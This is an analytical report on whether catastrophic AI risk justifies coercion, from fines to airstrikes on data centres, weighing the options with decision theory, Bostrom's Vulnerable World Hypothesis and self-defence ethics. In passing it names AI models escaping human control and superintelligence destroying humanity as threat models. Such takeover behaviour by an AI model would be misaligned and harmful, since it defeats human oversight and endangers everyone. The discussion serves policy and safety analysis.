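# Catastrophic risk and the use of force against AI misuse

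## The question, the three answers and the argument to be tested

Catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or bring down a civilisation, even though the chance in any one year may be small. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples, and in recent years many scientists and company heads have added advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. Some people argue that because such a disaster would be so large, measures that would be too harsh against an ordinary danger become acceptable. The question is how far that argument holds when the danger comes from AI. It might support a total ban backed by military force, only the inspections, fines and trials that governments already use for aircraft and medicines, or, if it fails badly enough, no compulsory rules at all.

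In this report, catastrophic-risk framing means presenting an activity mainly as a possible cause of mass death or civilisational collapse, even if the chance is small. AI misuse means intentionally or recklessly using or building AI in ways that gravely endanger others.

### A ladder of measures

A government that finds someone doing something dangerous with AI can send a warning. If that fails, it can impose a fine, withdraw a licence, arrest the people responsible, or seize the computer chips on which the work runs. More severe options are sabotage by cyberattack and, at the extreme, an airstrike on the data centre that houses the chips. Force here means physical coercion or the credible threat of it. It becomes visible at arrest, but it also backs the milder measures, because a company that refuses to pay a fine will eventually face bailiffs who can seize its property. An airstrike on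 a half-built data centre would be preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is neither under way nor imminent, which is much harder to justify than stopping an attack in progress.

Which measures make sense depends on whom they target. A person who deliberately uses an AI system to attack a hospital's network has already broken the criminal law, and the difficulty is finding them. A firm that develops AI recklessly usually intends no harm. It has an address, a bank account and managers who want to avoid prison, so fines, inspections and licences can all influence it to some degree. American policy already treats the two differently. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential order of 2 June 2026 that makes criminal enforcement against AI-enabled cyberattacks a priority but offers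 developers only a voluntary framework.

A state that defies an international ban poses a different problem, because no higher court can send police to enforce the ban. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, imagines North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. A fine would have no effect, and an airstrike would risk war with a country that he says has around 50 nuclear bombs.

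### Three answers

Total prohibition is a ban on a whole activity, with no licensed exceptions. Its best-known advocates want to ban superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, because they expect it to kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls for a law against any further escalation of general AI capabilities, with a conventional airstrike as the last resort against anyone who defies it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, turns the idea into a draft agreement, framed at first as a pact between the United States and China. Under its central limit, as given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), no training run may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times that amount, so the ban would cover training runs as large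 as those behind products already on sale. Even this proposal includes a good deal of licensing, since smaller runs, down to 10²², could go ahead with approval and inspectors on site.

The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, arguing that companies would move abroad or invest in better algorithms. They propose export controls, sanctions and embargoes against countries that break the worldwide ban, and they recognise a right of self-defence against states that pursue superintelligence. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*.

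No enforcement means leaving an activity without compulsory rules of its own, and people support it for different reasons. Some want no rules specific to AI but would still prosecute people who do harm with it. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes people who hit someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for how manufacturers make hammers. President Donald Trump took a similar line in September 2026, when he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, softens this position slightly by accepting a small compulsory rule on development, a national requirement that developers of the more powerful models disclose basic facts about them.

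Others rely on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee on each company's board to read the auditors' reports. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The Standard's *Trump dismisses AI safety alarm* (2026) reports that two weeks before the accord Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said pausing and pacing are "voluntary things" a company could do if it felt out of control. The Paris Call of November 2026 extends the approach to governments, which agreed with several AI companies to share information about serious incidents. In Global News'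 *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau objects only to the lack of a regulator to follow up on the text. The September accord partly supports his objection, since it states that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

A few people reject force on principle. Leo Tolstoy did so on Christian grounds and extended the refusal to all government. The libertarian version starts from the idea that every law rests on violence, since armed officers will come for anyone who ignores a tax bill for long enough. Yudkowsky recalls absorbing this idea as a child and still accepts much of it, but now thinks that predictable, avoidable force differs in kind from banditry. None of the companies, officials and campaigners named above argues for refusing force completely. That position matters mainly as a limiting case,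 because it would rule out arresting even the person who attacked the hospital.

Ordinary coercive enforcement means published rules backed by inspection, fines, loss of licence, arrest and trial. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by government and for mandatory independent audits. They wrote of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" in their letter, which one signatory, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), published. Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed it. A person can consistently support audits now and a ban later, and the camps overlap more than their slogans suggest.

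Legislators and some of the companies have moved in the same direction. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care, and send in government auditors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would require regular outside evaluation, but the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Anthropic's bill responds to catastrophic risk with a court hearing, so the catastrophic-risk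 framing alone does not pick out one of the three answers. People who go from "this could kill everyone" to airstrikes must be relying on further assumptions.

### Expected loss, legitimate force, deterrence and prevention

Expected loss is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has an expected loss of 8 million lives, eight times the expected loss from the certain death of a million. The value of a policy therefore depends on how much it lowers the chance. If a treaty lowered the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, though probably nobody would ever see the difference.

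The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims, within a territory, the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the state concentrates violence without renouncing it. A court officer who removes a company's servers under a judge's order exercises that monopoly, while an activist who burns the same servers violates it, even if the activist acts out of sincere fear. Weber's definition describes how people come to accept a claim to use force, but it does not establish that the state uses force well. It also applies only within a territory. No one holds such a monopoly over the whole world, so an airstrike on a foreign data centre lacks the authority that the monopoly gives a police raid.

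Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose by it, while denial removes the means, whatever the actor expects. The MIRI draft uses both. For denial, it would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (roughly $500,000 worth of hardware) into monitored buildings. To deter violations, it also threatens sanctions and, in the extreme, attack. The threat of an airstrike is deterrence, but if the strike is carried out, deterrence has failed and the strike serves as denial.

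A government can punish misuse after it happens or try to prevent it. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* illustrates the choice with fraud. The government can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require everyone who builds a tool useful for fraud to assess in advance how someone might abuse it. The firm prefers prosecution, which it considers cheaper for small companies and better targeted. That is a reasonable position on fraud, because victims can recover some of their money and punishment deters other fraudsters. It is a poor approach to a disaster that would leave no courts to punish anyone. Punishment could then work only as a threat, and only against people who expect both to survive and to be caught.

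### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument for using force against AI misuse needs five premises:

1. The expected loss from the misuse is very large.
2. Force would reduce it.
3. Nothing milder would do as well.
4. Force would not create a comparable danger of its own.
5. The people using force are entitled to use it.

Much of this fits into a single comparison. Let *p* be the chance of disaster without force, *p′* the chance with it, and *L* the size of the loss. Let *c* be the harm that force is certain to do, *q* the chance that it sets off some other disaster, and *W* the size of that one. Force lowers the total expected loss only if

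(*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *c* + *q* × *W*.

Suppose the measure that saves 800,000 expected lives in the example above is an airstrike that might start a nuclear war killing 100 million people. Even if the strike itself harmed nobody, the expected deaths from war would exceed the expected lives saved if the chance of war were above 0.8 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the conclusion can depend on small probabilities that nobody knows well. They also show why each rung of the ladder and each kind of actor needs a separate argument. Arresting someone who is preparing an attack easily meets all five premises, while bombing a nuclear-armed state may fail several.

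Forecasts and decision theory bear on the size of the expected loss. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build human-level AI, points out that several independent routes to catastrophe make the overall probability higher than any one of them does. Three independent risks of 1 per cent each, for instance, come to just under 3 per cent. Definitions can also shape the argument without readers noticing. MIRI's annotated draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hardly anyone would call such a system safe to build, so the dispute becomes how close a given training run comes to producing one. A further question in decision theory is whether anyone should multiply tiny, uncertain probabilities by enormous losses at all.

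Models of deterrence, the history of nuclear and biological weapons and studies of policing help to judge whether force would reduce the loss. Yudkowsky argues that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing, since other researchers and companies would continue the work. Similarly, a government that destroys one data centre helps only if the work does not carry on in another. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, in an essay for Persuasion, thinks that governments could prevent this for now because so few firms make advanced chips, but warns that the opportunity is closing. Leahy and Alfour give one reason for this: training a model equal to GPT-2, an early language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. Restricting access to hardware becomes less effective as such savings spread.

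The claim that nothing milder would work depends on a comparison between milder measures and force. Showing that audits are imperfect does not establish it, because airstrikes are imperfect too. The relevant evidence comes from ordinary law enforcement in other fields and from the short record of enforcement against AI. The annotated treaty advises against starting with smaller steps, because its drafters think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer in time. This is more a judgement about timing than a finding about audits, and people who share the drafters' fear of extinction can reasonably disagree about it.

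History also bears on whether force would create a comparable danger. So does sociology, particularly the study of securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The danger might be a war, a government that keeps its emergency powers, or frightened people who take the law into their own hands. Surveys and case studies can provide some evidence about the last of these. The annotated treaty rates the creation of a single superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the two are comparable, a strike that risks such an exchange to prevent a superintelligence must reduce the probability of the superintelligence by much more than it raises the probability of the exchange. Yudkowsky believes that North Korea would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would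 accept the risk that it might.

The inequality leaves out whether the actor has the right to use force. If a private citizen and a court did the same thing to the same servers, with the same effect on the risk, most people would still say that only the court had the right. This premise has to be argued on ethical and legal grounds. Surveys can measure whom the public would trust with force, and history can show how those who held that power behaved, but neither can give anyone the right to use it.

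## Decision theory: when a small chance of disaster outweighs certain costs

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule is to add up each option's expected gains and losses and choose the option with the best total. This rule can justify very harsh measures against a small chance of catastrophe, but a modest change in the estimates can reverse that conclusion.

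### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Its chance is 2 per cent with no enforcement, 1 per cent with ordinary coercive enforcement and 0.5 per cent under a total ban backed by force. The ban also adds a chance *w* of a war that kills 2 billion people, perhaps because a nuclear-armed state defies the ban.

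Expected deaths from AI are then 160 million with no enforcement, 80 million with ordinary enforcement and 40 million under the ban. Moving from ordinary enforcement to the ban prevents 40 million expected deaths from AI but adds 2 billion × *w* expected deaths from war, so the ban is better only if *w* is below 2 per cent. Comparing the ban only with no enforcement gives a limit of 6 per cent. If the chance of war were 4 per cent, someone using that limit would choose the ban even though ordinary enforcement would save more lives in expectation.

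Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose that, for this reason, someone gives extinction a thousand times the weight of the 8 billion deaths, but counts only the deaths in a war that leaves 6 billion survivors. Ordinary enforcement then has an expected loss equal to 80 billion deaths. The ban's expected loss is 40 billion, plus at most 2 billion for the war, so the ban has the lower expected loss even if war is certain. The same is true for any weight above fifty.

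This result assumes that the survivors of the war always recover. If such a war had a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation for good, that outcome would also get the thousandfold weight. A 10 per cent chance of war would then cancel the ban's whole advantage.

The ban might also make permanent tyranny more likely. A government or alliance strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could use the same inspectors and weapons to stay in power forever. Suppose someone considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, because it too would ruin the whole future. An increase of half a percentage point in the risk of tyranny is then as bad as 40 billion deaths, which cancels the ban's entire benefit. If the ban raises the risk by more than that, ordinary enforcement is better again, whatever the chance of war.

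With *t* for the added chance of tyranny, the expected losses, in equivalent deaths, are:

| Policy | Deaths only | Extinction weighted × 1,000 | Tyranny added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 160 million | 160 billion | 160 billion |
| Ordinary enforcement | 80 million | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Forcible ban | 40 million + 2 billion × *w* | 40 billion + 2 billion × *w* | 40 billion + 2 billion × *w* + 8 trillion × *t* |

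The thousandfold weight multiplies both extinction and tyranny, so it doesn't affect the last comparison, apart from the small term for war. If the two are equally bad, the ban has to lower the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction could accept a ban that raises the chance of tyranny by up to one percentage point.

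All of this assumes that force would halve the remaining risk, but scholars disagree about whether strikes on nuclear programmes have slowed or hastened them. A ban that left the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and carried any risk of war would be worse than ordinary enforcement.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If we give extinction enough weight, almost any reduction in its probability outweighs any ordinary harm. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the willingness to give up a certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of gaining something vastly better or avoiding something vastly worse. Yudkowsky named the best-known example "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. An unarmed stranger demands money and threatens, if refused, to kill an astronomical number of people by magic. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a number so large that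 the expected deaths outweigh the loss of a wallet. Anyone who follows the standard rule of maximizing expected value must then pay.

A cut from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent is not tiny in this sense, and people buy insurance against smaller chances. But a single act of force might reduce the risk by far less. If destroying one data centre lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, the strike would still count as saving 8 million lives under the thousandfold weight. That calculation could justify killing thousands of people based on a guess that nobody could ever check. Many ethicists would object that this violates proportionality, a separate moral limit that applies whatever the calculation shows.

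Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. In the illustrative example, a ceiling below fifty times the deaths would make the chance of war matter again, but any particular ceiling is hard to justify on principle. Others ignore probabilities below some threshold. A planner can get round that rule by dividing a large risk into small pieces. For example, a thousand reckless training runs could each fall just below a threshold of one in a million and together carry a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

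Some people accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has odd consequences. Most people would give up a certain benefit for a 99 per cent chance of one ten times as good. If they keep accepting trades on those terms, after 1,000 trades they have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of something unimaginably good, and they judged every trade an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake.

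A person can refuse to pay the mugger without settling that dispute. Some other stranger might punish everyone who pays, and the victim has no good reason to think this less likely than the mugger's claim being true. The same reasoning applies to tyranny in the illustrative example. If both options risk an enormous loss, counting only one of those losses is an arithmetic mistake.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

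Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk, and Sunstein thinks AI may present some cases of it. He also describes intermediate cases, such as a catastrophic risk that regulators can place only somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent. If that were the range under ordinary enforcement, and a ban would halve the risk, the acceptable chance of a war killing 2 billion people would be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

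A risk estimate depends on the structure of the model as well as the numbers in it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail: a technical limit on AI, a cultural decision to stop, AI with suitable goals, and reliable safety measures. If each safeguard had an even chance of failing, independently of the rest, the chance of destruction would be 1 in 16. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should reach a higher figure than first appears, because of how the safeguards relate to one another.

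Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It does not favour the ban in the illustrative example, because extinction remains possible under all three policies, so their worst outcomes tie. If the next-worst outcomes break the tie, the ban loses, since only the ban can cause the war. Maximin would favour the ban if the ban made extinction impossible and did not itself risk anything as bad. Even then, maximin would not count what people gave up, including a chance that advanced AI might cure many diseases.

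The precautionary principle is less exact. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarises it as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm, and to be cautious until safety is established. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and call for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle forbids a company from training its next model and a government from bombing the company's data centre, because neither can prove that its action is safe. People who apply the principle to only one of these actions have usually decided beforehand which danger they will examine.

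*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends precautions against catastrophic worst-case outcomes. Sunstein gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate but whose benefits come much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. These are good reasons to act sooner and spend more than a legislature otherwise would, but they do not establish whether to spend the money on inspections or military force.

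In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applies the idea of a financial option to irreversible harms. When regulators do not know how large or likely such a harm is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, an option could be a register of large chip clusters or a legal power to halt a training run. Deaths from an airstrike are also irreversible, so the same reasoning counts against striking early. It would also count against waiting if dangerous AI were about to become too cheap and widespread for anyone to stop.

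The precautionary principle can also give different answers depending on how many decisions are considered at once. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that one more slightly better AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits. Considered alone, it does not call for precaution, and the principle may not even permit a ban. But the combined risk of all such decisions may be enough to justify one. If 1,000 releases each added a 0.002 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total would be just under 2 per cent. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that determines how many decisions to consider together, and given the record on climate change, she doubts that politicians will take the long-term view.

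Her point also applies to force. A single confrontation over a foreign data centre might carry only a 0.2 per cent chance of a war killing 2 billion people, well below the 2 per cent limit in the illustrative example. But a permanent ban might involve many confrontations, and twenty of them would bring the chance of such a war to almost 4 per cent.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the best-known argument that catastrophic risk can justify exceptional powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck.

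His main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If anyone could have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, he expects many cities would have been destroyed, even under strict surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People have many different motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy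 civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. The war in the illustrative example kills a quarter of humanity, so it would itself count as devastation.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

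- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with apocalyptic motives are enough to cause it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, gain both the means to devastate civilisation and strong incentives to use them.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
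- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they wrongly believe it is worth the risk.

Bostrom illustrates hidden danger with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test, other scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks humanity was fortunate that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

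He thinks milder responses would not protect against every type. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence works on people who want to avoid punishment, but not on the apocalyptic residual, who would act even if they were certain to be caught. He considers it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. A general defence would therefore need preventive policing that stops such people before they act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

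Nick Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

An emergency might leave only hours or days to react, which is a reason to build such a system in advance and leave it on standby. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one during a panic.

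He says that a single superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, provide enough global governance for the purposes of the hypothesis. The hypothesis does not require the superpower to use only legitimate means, so even if the hypothesis is true, anyone who uses such power still needs a separate argument that they are entitled to use it.

Bostrom's conclusion is more limited than readers often realize. He claims only a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves open whether it is true, says almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies, and doesn't judge whether they are worthwhile overall. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and tighter customer checks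 by biotechnology suppliers. Ordinary coercive enforcement is enough to implement all of these.

For AI, the choice of remedy depends on the type of vulnerability. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world example of Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Monitoring every citizen would do little to prevent such a race, and he suspects that stronger domestic control might worsen conflict between states. An agreement between governments, with inspectors in a limited number of data centres, would suit the problem better. But if training costs keep falling as they did for GPT-2, dangerous AI could become a Type-1 vulnerability, and controlling it would require watching far more people.

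In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and thinks people disagree about AI largely because they fall at different points on it.

A good safety record does not rule out a catastrophe. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until someone who understood the chemistry started one that consumed everything. He takes such possibilities seriously, but he wants to keep liberal institutions and make the market favor safer technology, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the dangers they create.

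### Repression and tyranny as dangers of their own

Bostrom's remedy might create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. Increasing surveillance would then produce more such people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends opposing totalitarian movements, deradicalising potential attackers and mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

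Ćirković's evidence comes from fiction. In Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The story makes it believable that state repression could turn someone against humanity, but we can't tell from a novel how often this happens. Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not state repression. Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

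Bostrom's reasoning suggests the effect may be modest. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new technology might require anywhere from one attacker to thousands. Doubling the residual should then raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Surveillance that doubled the number of would-be attackers but stopped 99 in 100 of them would leave a fiftieth of the original number free to act. Ćirković's objection is stronger against surveillance that angers many people and catches few of them.

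The risk of tyranny is a more serious objection. A world government with near-total surveillance would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would use AI to analyse surveillance recordings, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to break out, so it would possess the technologies that made it seem necessary. If a faction captured it, no independent country would remain to resist or to show that people could live differently. Bostrom recognises this danger of a single point of failure.

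Milder controls could also concentrate power. Governments can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, because uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, power and bombs. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and inspectors may struggle to identify a dangerous use without learning a lot about the harmless ones. Whoever ran a strict worldwide system would control a resource that companies, armies and governments all want.

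Supporters of a ban can reply that the MIRI draft treaty targets clusters of more than 16 advanced chips, which leaves ordinary users alone, and that strict controls could end once researchers had made AI safe. The size threshold is a real safeguard as long as small clusters remain harmless. A promise to end the controls is a weaker safeguard, because the officials judging whether the danger had passed would lose their powers if they decided it had.

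No one can reliably estimate the resulting chance of permanent tyranny. In the illustrative example, half a percentage point of this risk was enough to reverse the result, and no existing method could estimate it that precisely. This uncertainty undermines confidence both in supporting a forcible ban and in opposing one, but it gives both sides a reason to prefer controls that courts can review and that expire unless legislators renew them.

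### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from an attack or accident and recover from it. For AI misuse, it includes faster vaccine production, more secure software, and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail. Its best-known advocates are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat it as a main approach to AI risk.

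The case for resilience is strongest when nobody knows which disaster is coming. Better vaccine production helps against both natural and engineered pandemics, whereas a ban on large training runs doesn't help if the danger comes from smaller models. A ban can also fail completely if one state secretly breaks it, while a society with many separate defences can usually lose one and still function.

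In the example, suppose that ordinary enforcement leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and that better defences would halve the death toll. Expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 40 million, the same as under a ban that carried no risk of war. If extinction counts a thousand times as much, the gain is far greater, because 4 billion people would survive the disaster and humanity would not go extinct.

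People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would reject that example, since on their view no defence would leave survivors. Resilience may also come too late. An attacker may need a dangerous technology to work only once, whereas defenders need protection almost everywhere, and distributing a vaccine can take a long time after its discovery. Bostrom warns that for some technologies adequate protection may be much harder to develop than the means of destruction. Resilience therefore works well against many cyberattacks and some biological ones, but poorly against an AI system that can defeat every defence.

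It suits some slower dangers better than a ban does. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes sudden catastrophes from those that build up as AI spreads through connected institutions and gradually weakens them. She compares the second kind to a financial crisis, in which banks run down their reserves for years without obvious harm until a shock makes many of them fail at once. Central banks now use stress tests to look for such weaknesses. Destroying one advanced data centre would do little to reduce a danger spread across thousands of ordinary systems.

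Vredenburgh also doubts that societies can safely rely on learning from accidents. An accident would have to be severe enough to bring about a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive. A regulator who deliberately relaxed safety rules hoping for such an accident would be using the accident's victims merely as a means. Stress tests could reveal some of the same weaknesses without harming anyone, but regulators would need access to companies' systems, and some companies will refuse unless the law compels them.

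## Ethical arguments about who may use force, and when

A calculation of expected deaths leaves out who created the danger and whether the people an airstrike would kill had done anything to lose their right not to be killed. Philosophers who study self-defence start with those questions. Most ask whether the target is liable to force, whether the force is necessary and proportionate, and whether it has a reasonable prospect of success.

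### Four tests for defensive force

A person is liable to a defensive harm if inflicting it would not wrong them. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, gives the example of Bob, who attacks a stranger and will break the stranger's arm unless the stranger breaks Bob's little finger. By attacking, Bob has made himself liable to a broken finger, but not to death. If killing Bob were the only way to save the arm, it would be disproportionate, and the stranger would have to accept the injury. The stranger should also hold back if breaking Bob's finger would do enormous harm to an innocent bystander, even though Bob would be just as liable.

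McMahan (2021), in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, describes necessity as a ban on causing more harm than the aim requires. Arridge finds a strict version of this unfair to victims. Suppose a victim could stop an attacker either by hitting him hard or by tickling his cheek with a feather, but cannot know that the attacker is ticklish. Strict necessity would allow only the feather. Arridge prefers a test of efficacy, which takes into account what the victim could know and what was likely to work. For political violence this is a large concession, because it lets people choose harsher methods that look more certain over peaceful ones that might succeed.

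Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone liable. Kimberly Ferzan bases liability on culpable wrongdoing. Jeff McMahan thinks that moral responsibility for a threat can be enough, even without blame, and Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it enough that someone was about to violate another person's rights. Jonathan Quong bases liability on whether the person is treating others as if they lacked the moral claims that protect them. Arridge points out that all four accept that a culpable wrongdoer is liable. They disagree about people who endanger others in good faith, and many AI developers would say that, at worst, they belong to that group.

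### An attacker, a firm and a state

Someone preparing to release a pathogen that an AI model helped them design is liable on any of these accounts. Police can usually arrest them, so shooting them would be unnecessary unless the release were moments away. A prison sentence would stop them from carrying out the plan, and it is a small harm compared with thousands of deaths. But it can be hard to tell who is planning an attack, since a student who asks a chatbot alarming questions about viruses may be writing an essay. Criminal law therefore usually requires a substantial step towards the crime for a charge of attempt, while weaker evidence may justify only a search.

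A firm training a model that it believes is safe is a harder case. If its staff tested the model carefully and had good grounds for their belief, they are not culpable. They could be liable only under accounts like McMahan's or Thomson's, and only if the model really is dangerous. If managers skipped the tests, or privately put the chance of disaster at several per cent and carried on, they are reckless. The firm's payroll clerk and a hospital that rents space on the same servers are not liable.

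The necessity requirement rules out most of the harsher options against a firm, because a judge can order it to stop a training run. The firm would lose money, but nobody would be killed, and it could start again if the judge was wrong. Police need to force entry only if the firm defies the order. Whether stopping one firm does any good depends on whether its rivals have to stop as well.

McMahan believes that some civilians are legitimate targets in war, such as an academic physicist who would otherwise produce an atom bomb for the Nazis. Treating an AI researcher the same way would be a mistake. The physicist is arming a government that is fighting a war of aggression, no outsider can get a court order against him, and the bomb would not be built without him. A researcher in California is subject to the courts, probably thinks the work will do good, and has many colleagues who could take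 over.

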